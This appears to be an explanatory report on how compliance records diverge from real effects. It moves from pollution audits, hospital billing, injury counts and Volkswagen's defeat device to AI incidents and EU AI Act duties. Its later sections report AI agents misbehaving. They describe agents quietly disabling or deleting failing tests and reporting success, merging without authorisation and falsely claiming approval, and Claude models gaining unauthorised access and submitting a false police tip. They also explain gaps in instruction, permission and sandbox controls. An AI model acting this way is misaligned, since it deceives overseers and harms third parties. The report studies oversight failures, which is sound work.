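This comparison does not separately measure whether automation made the air cleaner. It isolates the change in the record by looking at a moment when the air should have stayed much the same. Anyone who plotted the official figures across that date without knowing about the switch would think pollution had suddenly become much worse.

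After automated monitoring corrected the pollution record, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Greenstone and colleagues infer that the earlier figures had led people to buy too little protection. Falsified records can therefore increase the harm from a violation even when they did not cause the violation.

Automation may not have ended the problem for good. The newer study in the ABFER slides links a later reform, through procurement, to underreporting and weaker enforcement, with collusive ties forming in response to the reform. Someone still has to buy, run and maintain an automatic monitor, and that person can become a new target for influence.

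### Hospital infections and hospital bills

In October 2008 Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra for certain preventable conditions that patients acquired during their stay. A hospital could respond by preventing infections or by changing its bills. If it marked an infection as present when the patient arrived, it could still collect the extra payment. It also had less reason to list an infection that no longer increased its payment.

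*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) therefore used infection surveillance data instead of bills. The data came from hospitals in the National Healthcare Safety Network, which collects infection reports for public health. The study followed two infections that the policy targeted, bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary tract infections from urinary catheters. For comparison, it followed pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not target. Researchers using this design, an *interrupted time series*, check whether a trend changes when a policy starts. If the untargeted infection changes in the same way as the targeted ones, something other than the policy is probably responsible.

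The policy had no measurable effect on either targeted infection. Bloodstream infections became rarer, but the trade magazine Managed Care reported that they had already been falling by 4.8% a quarter before the policy. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 18% in a year without any new policy, so comparing only the year before with the year after would have made Medicare's policy look successful.

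MDedge, a medical news service, reported that the finding held for hospitals of every size, region and type of ownership. It also held in states without mandatory infection reporting, and two years after the policy began. One possible explanation is that the lost payments were too small to matter to a hospital.

A study that relied on bills could have reached the wrong conclusion. If hospitals responded by *upcoding* (here, billing for a hospital-acquired infection as if the patient had arrived with it), the bills would list fewer hospital-acquired infections even if just as many patients caught them.

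The surveillance data also have a weakness, because hospital staff supply them. But the nonpayment rule was applied to bills, so a hospital could not recover a lost payment by changing its surveillance report. Two records from the same organisation can differ in reliability if money depends on only one of them.

### Estimating injuries that are on neither list

The back-checks in Gujarat gave the researchers a trusted measurement to compare with each audit. The United States has two large records of workplace injuries, both incomplete. One is claims for workers' compensation, the state insurance systems that pay people hurt at work. The other is a yearly survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) used the overlap between the two records to estimate how many injuries were missing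 from both.

Biologists first used *capture-recapture* to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the whole population they marked the first time. With two lists of sizes n₁ and n₂ that have m cases in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose 60 injuries are on the compensation list and 50 are in the survey, with 30 in both. The survey includes half of the compensation cases. If it also includes half of all injuries, there were 60 × 50 / 30 = 100 injuries in total. The two lists contain 80 different injuries, so the other 20 are on neither.

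This works only if being on one list makes an injury no more or less likely to be on the other. Boden and Ozonoff expected it to be more likely, because at some firms one person handles both the survey and the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never tells a supervisor about will very rarely reach either system.

They expressed this dependence as an odds ratio. A ratio of 3 means that the odds of being on the compensation list are three times as high for an injury in the survey as for one that isn't. In the small example, the number of injuries on neither list is 20 times the odds ratio.

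| Odds ratio | Injuries on neither list | Estimated total | Share on the compensation list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent lists) | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 33% |

All three rows use the same two lists, so the lists alone are not enough to determine which row is right. When the lists are positively dependent, the simple formula underestimates the total and makes both records look more complete than they are. Negative dependence has the opposite effect. It might occur if employers left an injury out of the survey because they had already reported it elsewhere.

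The real calculation covered private employers in six states from 1998 to 2001. Boden and Ozonoff included only injuries that kept people off work for longer than the state's waiting period, which was three days in five states and seven in New Mexico. They matched cases by details such as name, employer and date of injury. After weighting for the survey's sampling, they had 200,254 compensation cases and 110,312 survey cases in Washington State, with 104,664 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 211,060 cases, of which about 5,160 were on neither list.

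After adjustment for differences such as age, industry and type of injury, compensation systems recorded an estimated 65% to 93% of injuries, depending on the state, and the survey recorded 51% to 76%. Across the six states, compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries and the survey missed almost 340,000, including about 69,000 that were in neither. These estimates assume that being in one list doesn't change an injury's chance of being in the other. If the odds of being in one list were five times as high for injuries in the other list as for injuries not in it, compensation systems would have missed more than 450,000 injuries and the survey more than 610,000.

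Other evidence suggests that estimates assuming independent lists are too high. A household survey in Oregon implied that compensation claims covered 54% to 61% of injuries, while Boden and Ozonoff estimated 77% assuming independent lists and 61% assuming an odds ratio of 5. The comparison is imperfect because the household survey also included injuries that cost no working time, which people are less likely to claim for.

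Underreporting also distorts comparisons. The employer survey captured about 76% of injuries in West Virginia and 55% in Washington. If workers in both states got hurt equally often, West Virginia would appear 38% more dangerous only because its employers reported more. Changes in law can also distort comparisons over time. Boden and Ozonoff cite Boden and Ruser's earlier finding that laws making compensation claims harder reduced reports of lost-time injuries in the federal survey by 10%, even though the survey has its own reporting rules.

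Much of this underreporting can happen without deliberate concealment. Boden and Ozonoff point out that the person who fills in the injury log may never have learned the rules, and that some injuries come to light only after the employer has sent in the survey. They also mention fear of inspections and of retaliation. Their method estimates how many injuries are missing but not why, and they tested no remedy. Pierce, Nestoriak and Boden, in *Using Capture‐Recapture Analysis to Identify Factors Associated with Differential Reporting*, later examined which factors are associated with the gaps.

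### Cars that passed in the laboratory

In Volkswagen's case, unlike the others, the official measurements were accurate. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to submit results from a published test procedure. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and ran the full emissions controls only during it. Under US law, such software is a *defeat device*.

The first clear evidence came from researchers who weren't looking for fraud. The director of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, told Scientific American that the council had found high emissions from diesel cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were too lax (*Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*). The council paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three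 cars with portable instruments and drove them on fixed routes in California, as described in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. According to Scientific American, the cars were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW.

The table gives their emissions of nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
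|---|---|---|---|
| Certification cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| City driving in Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |

In the laboratory, both Volkswagens emitted less than half the legal limit. On the road, the Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit, and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The portable instruments did not cause the difference. When Thompson and colleagues ran them alongside the laboratory's equipment during a certification test of the Passat, the portable instruments read 0.015 and the laboratory's read 0.018. The engines were also warm before each road test, which should have lowered emissions, because they are usually highest after a cold start.

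The road tests showed that the laboratory figures did not describe ordinary driving, but they did not prove that anyone had cheated. The BMW also reached almost ten times the limit on the hills, so hard driving can raise emissions greatly. Thompson and colleagues discussed technical causes such as an undersized catalyst, and took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the two cars had no malfunction. They also warned against generalising from three vehicles. Regulators then had to find out why the road and laboratory results differed.

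In its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that from about May 2006 its employees had agreed to deceive regulators and customers. Supervisors had realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the new US emissions limits and still attract enough buyers.

Volkswagen's software reduced the pollution leaving the exhaust during a test, so nobody had to alter a reading. The California regulator's own laboratory recorded the low figures for the Jetta and the Passat, so an independent record did not expose the problem either. The record was accurate, but it covered only about 30 minutes that were not representative. Auditors who compare records should therefore also find out whether the audited party can tell when someone is measuring. As in Gans and Holden's incentive model, advance knowledge of an audit can make even a severe penalty ineffective.

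The fraud covered about 590,000 vehicles, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's timeline *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency began screening for defeat devices, and Volkswagen agreed to pay billions of dollars in penalties and settlements. From January 2017, regulators approved modifications to many of the cars, but they rejected one proposed for Passats with manual gearboxes. Approval is good evidence that the remedy reached the cars themselves, but measuring how much pollution it prevented would require repeating the road tests on modified cars.

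### Which remedies changed the effect

| Case | Remedy | Official record | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | New rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors | Fewer reports of compliance | Less pollution, mainly from the dirtiest plants |
| China | Automated monitors | Reported particles up 35% | Change in air quality not measured; more searches for masks and filters |
| Medicare | No extra payment for some infections | Reported bloodstream infections kept falling, as before the policy | No measurable effect on infections |
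| Workplace injuries | None tested | Many injuries missing | Estimated, with wide uncertainty |
| Volkswagen | Road tests, then penalties and modified cars | Laboratory results discredited | Regulators approved modifications to many cars |

The reported figures are a poor guide to which remedies were worthwhile. In Gujarat and China, the figures got worse when a reform made them more accurate. Ranking the three policies by reported results alone would put Medicare's first, even though reported bloodstream infections fell no faster under it than the earlier trend predicted.

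Accurate records changed real-world outcomes where somebody had the power and the will to act on them. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and in the year before the experiment about one plant in ten had lost its utilities at least once. Honest audits made little difference among plants only slightly over the limit, where the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties. The road tests of the Volkswagens would have changed nothing on their own, but regulators could refuse to let the company sell its cars.

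It also mattered who wrote the record that triggered the penalty. Medicare tied payment to a code that the hospital entered, so a hospital could change the code instead of the care. In Gujarat, factories had been buying favourable records from their auditors, and the reform made that harder before relying on the regulator's existing penalties. For a company that deploys AI agents, this is a reason not to base a team's bonus on the number of violations in a log that the same team maintains.

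### From factories and cars to software agents

The sizes of these effects can't be assumed to hold in other settings. The 80% fall in false reports depended on Gujarat's auditors and regulator, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The more general finding, that people distort records when they benefit and nobody checks, appears in enough different settings that it would be surprising if software companies were exempt.

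In the Gujarat study, plant owners cut pollution because they expected penalties. The equivalent party for an AI agent is the company that operates it, which can lose customers or pay a fine. Whether the agent itself would respond to better auditing depends on its training, and factory experiments cannot test that.

Outsiders will often find an agent's effects harder to measure than a car's emissions. Thompson and colleagues needed a car, instruments and a public road, but not Volkswagen's permission. An agent's refunds and emails leave traces in private systems, so an auditor has to get access from the bank, the mail provider or the company under investigation. Pollution is also continuous, so an engineer can still measure much the same thing ten days after the auditor. But an agent deletes a file only once, and if nobody independent recorded it at the time, the auditor can only set up a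 similar situation and watch what the agent does. The agent may behave differently if it recognises the test.

Capture-recapture could help an auditor who has two incomplete logs of an agent's actions, such as one from a network monitor and one from the services the agent calls. It would give an estimate where Zhao's rules allow only "undecidable". But the method works only if the logs failed for unrelated reasons. If both run on the same server, one outage removes the same entries from each, and the high overlap among the surviving entries will make the estimate of missing entries too low. If the agent has a route that neither log covers, such as the shop's gift cards, the estimate will be the same however often the agent used it. Retries also make entries harder to match, because an auditor must decide whether two similar entries describe one action or two.

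Software can check a larger share of records than field inspectors can. Back-checks in Gujarat required engineers to travel to a plant and take samples, so the researchers checked one reading in five. Comparing a shop's refund log with its bank ledger costs almost nothing per entry, so the shop could check every refund every night.

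## Incidents in deployed AI products and compliance services

Software makes it easy to compare records every night, but a company will do so only if it has some reason to doubt its log. In the summer of 2025, customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot had little reason to doubt theirs. Copilot is an AI assistant that can open a company's documents and summarise them for an employee. Each time it opens one, it should add an entry to the customer's audit log so the customer can later see who read what.

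### Files that Copilot read without an audit entry

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the expected log entry. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a small change in the wording of a request was enough to cause this, so a dishonest employee could have done it on purpose. It could also happen by chance, as it did for Korman, who was trying to generate log entries to test one of Pistachio's products.

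Copilot gave the employee the summary whether or not the log recorded the access, so the fault affected only the record. Korman does not say that Copilot opened files the employee had no right to read. But suppose a hospital searches the log to find out who looked at a patient's file in June. The search returns three names and no error, but a fourth person, who used Copilot, is missing from the log, so the hospital clears that person.

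Korman reported the problem to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's tracking page still listed its staff as trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft said that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that Korman could publish the next day. It rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical".

Microsoft also decided not to give the flaw a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws. In a message that Korman quotes, Microsoft said it issues these numbers "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would install itself. Korman objected that Microsoft's published policy said something else. Microsoft then cited the "important" rating, and Korman accepts that this reason is consistent with the policy but disagrees with the policy.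 On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers.

Microsoft's first reason is much weaker for a flaw in a log than for an ordinary flaw, where an automatic update ends the danger. The update makes future entries reliable, but it can't recreate entries that Copilot never wrote. A customer who had relied on the log in an investigation that spring needed to act, perhaps by checking other records or reopening the case, and could only do so if somebody told them about the flaw.

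Most of what is public about this case comes from Korman, whose employer sells security monitoring. Two public databases list the incident but add little confirmation. The summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) is AI-generated, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* qualifies its main claims with "reportedly" and "allegedly". Korman learned after publishing that Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security company Zenity, had found the same problem and disclosed it a year earlier, which is better support than the databases provide. If Bargury did find it then, customers' logs had been unreliable for at least a year. Korman's tests show that the gap in the logs was easy to produce, but they don't measure how many entries any customer lost.

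There may have been other gaps like this one. Datadog Security Labs examined Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and found that some administrator actions produced no log event even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. A customer who checked only the documentation could not have noticed the missing events.

### Grok's public replies and its other routes

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It has an account on the social network X, which users can prompt by mentioning it in a reply. Around the turn of 2026, people used it to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which the account posted publicly.

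On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers. Journalists quickly found that non-paying users could still edit images through other parts of X and Grok's separate app and website. X argued that the limit would help it hold abusers to account, presumably because a payment helps to identify the user, which would make the limit partly a detective control.

This restriction prevents some public humiliation, because the public reply itself causes that harm, and each reply Grok doesn't post prevents a little of it. The restriction leaves in place most of the harm that comes from the images existing and circulating, because a user can still make an image privately and send it to anyone.

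The Grok account's public replies were also a record of the images people made with it. Anyone could scroll through the posts and count the images, and the women in them could find out what people had made. Outsiders can't count images made in private chats. Suppose users make 1,000 such images a day, 900 in public replies and 100 in the app. X then stops all the public replies, and users make half of those 900 images in the app instead. The public count falls from 900 to zero, but the total falls only from 1,000 to 550, so an outsider relying on the public count would greatly overestimate the reduction.

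Unlike deleting log entries, this may leave xAI's own record of every request intact, and a regulator may be able to demand it. But it removes the independent record that people could read without asking the company.

The measures X announced on 14 January were closer to prevention. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. Where such images are illegal, X would also block users from generating them through the Grok account or the version of Grok built into X. These rules act on the creation of the image, since a refused request produces none. But the routes they named did not include Grok's separate app and website.

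Reporters at the Guardian soon used the standalone version to make sexualised videos from photographs of clothed women, and were able to post the results on X. Nine Reuters reporters then gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and each other, with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few prompts, the fall could easily be chance. The reporters also chose the prompts to test the limits, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. When Reuters asked about the results, xAI sent its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters also noted that the public Grok account was no longer producing images on the earlier scale.

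Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Ofcom welcomed the new measures but kept its case open. It also said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way British law treats chatbots. Its investigation therefore left out much the same activity as X's restrictions did. The reporters' tests are better evidence of what Grok still did in January than the opening of these investigations, which is not a finding that X broke the law.

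### The allegations against Delve

In both cases, someone outside the company could try the product and see what it did. A compliance certificate is much harder to check this way. A *SOC 2 report* is an independent accountant's opinion on how a service company protects its customers' data, and an *ISO 27001* certificate states that a company meets an international standard for managing information security. Companies ask their suppliers for these documents because they can't inspect the suppliers' systems themselves.

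Delve sold software that used AI to collect the evidence for such documents and get clients certified quickly. *The Delve Scandal*, by 1 Smart Business Story, says the company came out of the start-up programme Y Combinator and was valued at $300 million. Even an honest product of this type acts on records. For example, it may collect proof for the auditor that a client's laptops are encrypted, but only the encryption itself protects the data. The product can still improve security if an empty checklist box prompts a client to encrypt its laptops.

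*Delve*, a March 2026 post by the anonymous writer DeepDelver, accused the compliance company Delve of giving clients fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. The post also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them without doing the work. If this is true, a client could have been certified as encrypting its laptops when it wasn't, and because of the certificate it would have had less reason to check.

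The allegations drew on a leak. Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports in *The Delve Scandal* that a publicly accessible spreadsheet linked to hundreds of confidential draft audit reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 shared the same standard text, including the same grammatical mistakes. The auditors' conclusions and test results were allegedly complete before the clients submitted any evidence.

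Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. That is a reasonable explanation for the figure of 493 in 494, since honest auditors using one template would also produce nearly identical text. It doesn't explain the timing, because a template can supply the description of a test, but nobody can know the result before doing the test. The timing still isn't proof, because the leaked reports were drafts and an auditor might have replaced a placeholder result later. The strongest evidence would be a final, signed report describing a meeting or test that other records show never happened. Delve's clients could check this most easily, because they know whether their own boards met.

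According to 1 Smart Business Story, several of Delve's clients, including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival services. Delve also left Y Combinator. Neither fact proves fraud. A client may leave because its own customers no longer trust the certificate.

Delve's clients may also face legal risk. DeepDelver claimed that they were exposed to criminal liability under US health-privacy law and to heavy fines under European data-protection law. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says more cautiously that companies that relied on the certifications may be liable if the certifications are flawed. Neither account reports a court judgment or a regulator's decision, and the fabrication remains an allegation that Delve denies.

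### Three places to put a rule for a coding agent

A company can also overstate its controls in good faith by counting a written instruction as a block. This is easy to do with coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's early 2026 documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes no incident, but it is unusually clear about the difference and shows how three rules with the same wording can have very different force.

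Suppose a project folder contains a file of customer passwords, and the company has a rule that the agent must not read it.

| Where the company puts the rule | What applies it | If the agent tries to read the file anyway | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction file | The model, when it decides what to do | The read goes ahead | The model may overlook or misjudge the instruction |
| A permission setting | Claude Code itself, before it runs a tool call | Claude Code refuses | Routes that the setting does not cover |
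| A sandbox | The operating system, when a program tries to open the file | The operating system refuses | Programs that run outside the sandbox |

The documentation treats the instruction file as context for the model, not as enforced configuration. An instruction can still make a violation much less likely, because models follow most instructions, but nothing blocks the model if it tries to open the forbidden file.

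A permission setting works differently because the harness applies it. Claude Code will deny every request the model makes to open the file. But the harness checks only the requests it receives, which is again the problem of complete mediation. If the agent starts another program and that program opens the file, the harness may have received only a request to run a program.

A *sandbox* is a restricted area in which the operating system limits the files and network connections that a program can use. It acts when any program inside it, including one that the agent started indirectly, tries to open a file, so it doesn't need to interpret the agent's request. By default, if a command failed inside the sandbox, Claude Code could ask the user for permission to run it outside, where the sandbox offers no protection. Administrators could turn this option off. A user who approves such requests out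 of habit removes much of the protection.

All three rules could appear in a compliance report as "agent may not read customer passwords", so an auditor would need to ask which layer holds the rule.

AI agents sometimes break rules they have recognised. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI oversight lab Transluce, found agents that reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Others merged changes into the main version of a program without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. In one session, an agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted a failing one and reported the tests as converted. A failing test is a record of a possible fault, and deleting it makes the results look better without fixing any fault in the program.

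People can also make the opposite mistake and believe in a technical limit that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. The statement recorded what the test's builders intended and had no effect on the network.

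Anthropic has since added a control that acts earlier. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It can therefore stop the attempts it recognises as well as report them.

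### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The next incident happened in a test that intentionally gave the model internet access. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page that described an unsolved homicide and had a form for public tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page did not describe a suspect. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

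The only safeguard known to have covered the false tip was an instruction. Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or use accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive. But *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model therefore had to judge whether a false tip counted as destructive. Anthropic's interpretation is that Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but it says further analysis may change its view.

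Anthropic's test logs contained the false tip that Claude submitted to a police website, and so did the website's tip records, which Anthropic did not control. Nobody suppressed this evidence, but Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither organisation knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. The police then searched their own records, found the tip and confirmed that the system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

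Accounts differ slightly on when the police found out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report says the company shared the finding on 8 October, as soon as it had completed its technical review. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October and met them the next day, which may explain the difference. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

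The spam filter kept the false tip from reaching the detectives and using up their time, although it did not stop the model from submitting the form. In that respect it was a preventive mechanism, though nobody had installed it to protect the police from AI agents. It was also luck, because a more convincing tip with a name and telephone number might have got through. A filter that discards anonymous tips could also discard a true one.

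Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) places the tip in one of four groups of behaviour. In the other three, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, or got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House.

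### Reading the log or closing the route

Anthropic's main response was to turn off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Without a connection, the model can still write a tip to the police, but the form won't reach them. Unlike the safeguard it replaced, this one doesn't depend on how the model interprets "destructive" or on whether anyone reads the log that month.

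Such events are hard to find in logs at Anthropic's scale. To look for break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and that set contained a fourth. Staff noticed the missing set only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity, which does not rule out less severe ones. Anthropic published the result on 9 September and found the police tip 19 days later.

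Even a perfect search of this kind would have come too late to stop the first tip, but a faster one might have prevented further tips from the same test.

Suspending internet access for evaluations has drawbacks too. Researchers can no longer use internal evaluations to see how Claude behaves on live websites, which they need to know before customers use it there. The suspension also would not have prevented some of the incidents, which happened while staff were using Claude for their own work. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. For such work, Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, according to Bot Mutiny.

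Anthropic also built blocking software, which stopped all the reported cases in Anthropic's tests. This is a sensible first check, but it only weakly predicts how the software will do on new cases, because its developers knew what it had to catch. Restoring internet access will be a stronger test. Monitoring that can refuse an action before it runs would block the route, while monitoring that only flags transcripts afterwards would leave it open again, though someone would be more likely to notice.

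Anthropic found and published this incident itself. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who called the disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". The police records could have provided some of that verification, but the police had no reason to suspect that the tip came from a machine, and Anthropic did not know the tip existed.

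### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Where the mechanism acted | What continued | How it came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | On the audit log | File reads, some without an entry | A researcher was testing another product | Fix, but no notice to customers, according to Korman |
| Grok | On public replies, then on image generation by some routes | Sexualised images by other routes | Public posts, then reporters' tests | Wider restrictions; stock reply to Reuters |
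| Delve (alleged) | On compliance evidence and audit reports | Any weaknesses that the documents concealed | A leak and an anonymous post | Denial |
| Coding agents | On the model, the harness or the operating system | Whatever the chosen layer does not cover | Documentation and a study of real sessions | Anthropic documents the differences |
| Police tip | On the model, through instructions | Submission of a form | Anthropic searched its own logs | Live internet access suspended for internal evaluations |

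The Copilot audit log had no entries for the file reads, so a customer who read every line would still have missed them. In the Philadelphia police case, the entries existed in two places, but nobody looked at them. Better logging would have helped only the Copilot customers. After an incident, an organisation therefore needs to find out whether the record was missing or unread before it spends money on either problem.

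Grok is the hardest case to classify, because a public image is both a harm and the evidence of it. A refund or a file deletion is separate from its log entry, so it is usually clear which one a tool has changed. Removing published content reduces the harm and the evidence together. The same problem will arise with agents that post reviews, comments or advertisements. A platform can reduce the problem by counting what it removes and letting an outsider check the count.

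Only the Delve case involves an accusation of deliberate falsification, and its central facts are also the least certain. Copilot's entries could go missing without any employee at Microsoft being dishonest, and the police tip remained unknown for two months without anyone trying to hide it. Copilot's gap still counts as evidence suppression, but the police tip does not, because the violation was recorded well but nobody read the record.

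### How common the failure is

These cases can't show how often safety mechanisms act on records alone. A case is known only if somebody discovered it and made it public, so five known failures could mean that ten occurred and half became public, or that 5,000 occurred and one in a thousand did. The chance of disclosure also varies between companies. Anthropic publishes reports on its own models' misbehaviour, so a simple count of incidents would make it look worse than a company that doesn't.

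Failures of this type are especially unlikely to be discovered, because a well-hidden violation produces no complaint. A researcher found the gap in Copilot's log only because they happened to need the log for something else, and the claims about Delve emerged because somebody left a spreadsheet open to the public. The list omits failures that were not exposed by accidents like these, and those may be more serious.

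Zhang measured behaviour across 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own use of coding agents. Severe cases of evading a monitor appeared in around 2% of sessions (roughly 170), as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. At that rate, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 of each every day, though people who share their sessions publicly may not be typical users.

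This figure is the share of sessions in which an agent misbehaved, not the share of safety tools that fail to stop misbehaviour. To estimate how many tools fail, researchers would have to randomly sample tools in use, including those that nobody has complained about, and check each one against a record that the tool's owner does not control.

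## What laws and standards ask for

The rules that apply to a company determine whether it must stop its agent's forbidden actions or only record them. A rule can concern records, such as a requirement to keep a log; controls, such as a requirement to give staff a way to halt the system; or effects, such as a ban on causing a certain harm. A company can comply with a rule that only requires records by logging every violation without stopping any. The EU's AI Act covers all three, while most of the technical standards now in draft concern records.

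### Six duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies many of its strictest duties to *high-risk* systems. These include AI safety components in products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment or remote biometric identification (Annex III). A shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, in which case none of the duties in the table would apply to it.

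The *provider* is the company that puts a system on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The table follows the amended text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and on the European Commission's *Article 9* and *Article 73* pages.

| Article | Main requirement | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and test before release | Controls, judged by the risk that remains |
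| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Records |
| 14 | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system | Controls |
| 15 | Make the system accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level | Controls and performance |
| 19 | Keep the logs for at least six months | Records |
| 73 | Report serious incidents, then investigate and correct the cause | An effect, which triggers a report and then a correction |

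Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems it doesn't specify which fields to log, but remote biometric identification systems must record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

For the same systems, Article 14 forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If a deployer's software filled in two people's names automatically, the log would have all the required fields, but the deployer would break Article 14 each time it acted on an unverified match. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene but does not require them to approve each action, so an agent could send an email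 before anyone stopped it, and stopping it afterwards would not recall the email.

Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That covers an outside attacker but not an authorised employee who sets the log collector to drop entries.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Deployers have a parallel duty. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider may therefore still have the description of a control more than nine years after deleting the logs that could show whether it worked.

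Under Article 73, a *serious incident* is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report it within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a critical-infrastructure incident. These periods start when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they may never start if a company has filtered the evidence out of its own log.

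After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes, which gives the evidence some protection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. The AI Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission issued the draft on 26 September, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

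### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 9, 12, 14, 15 and 19 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

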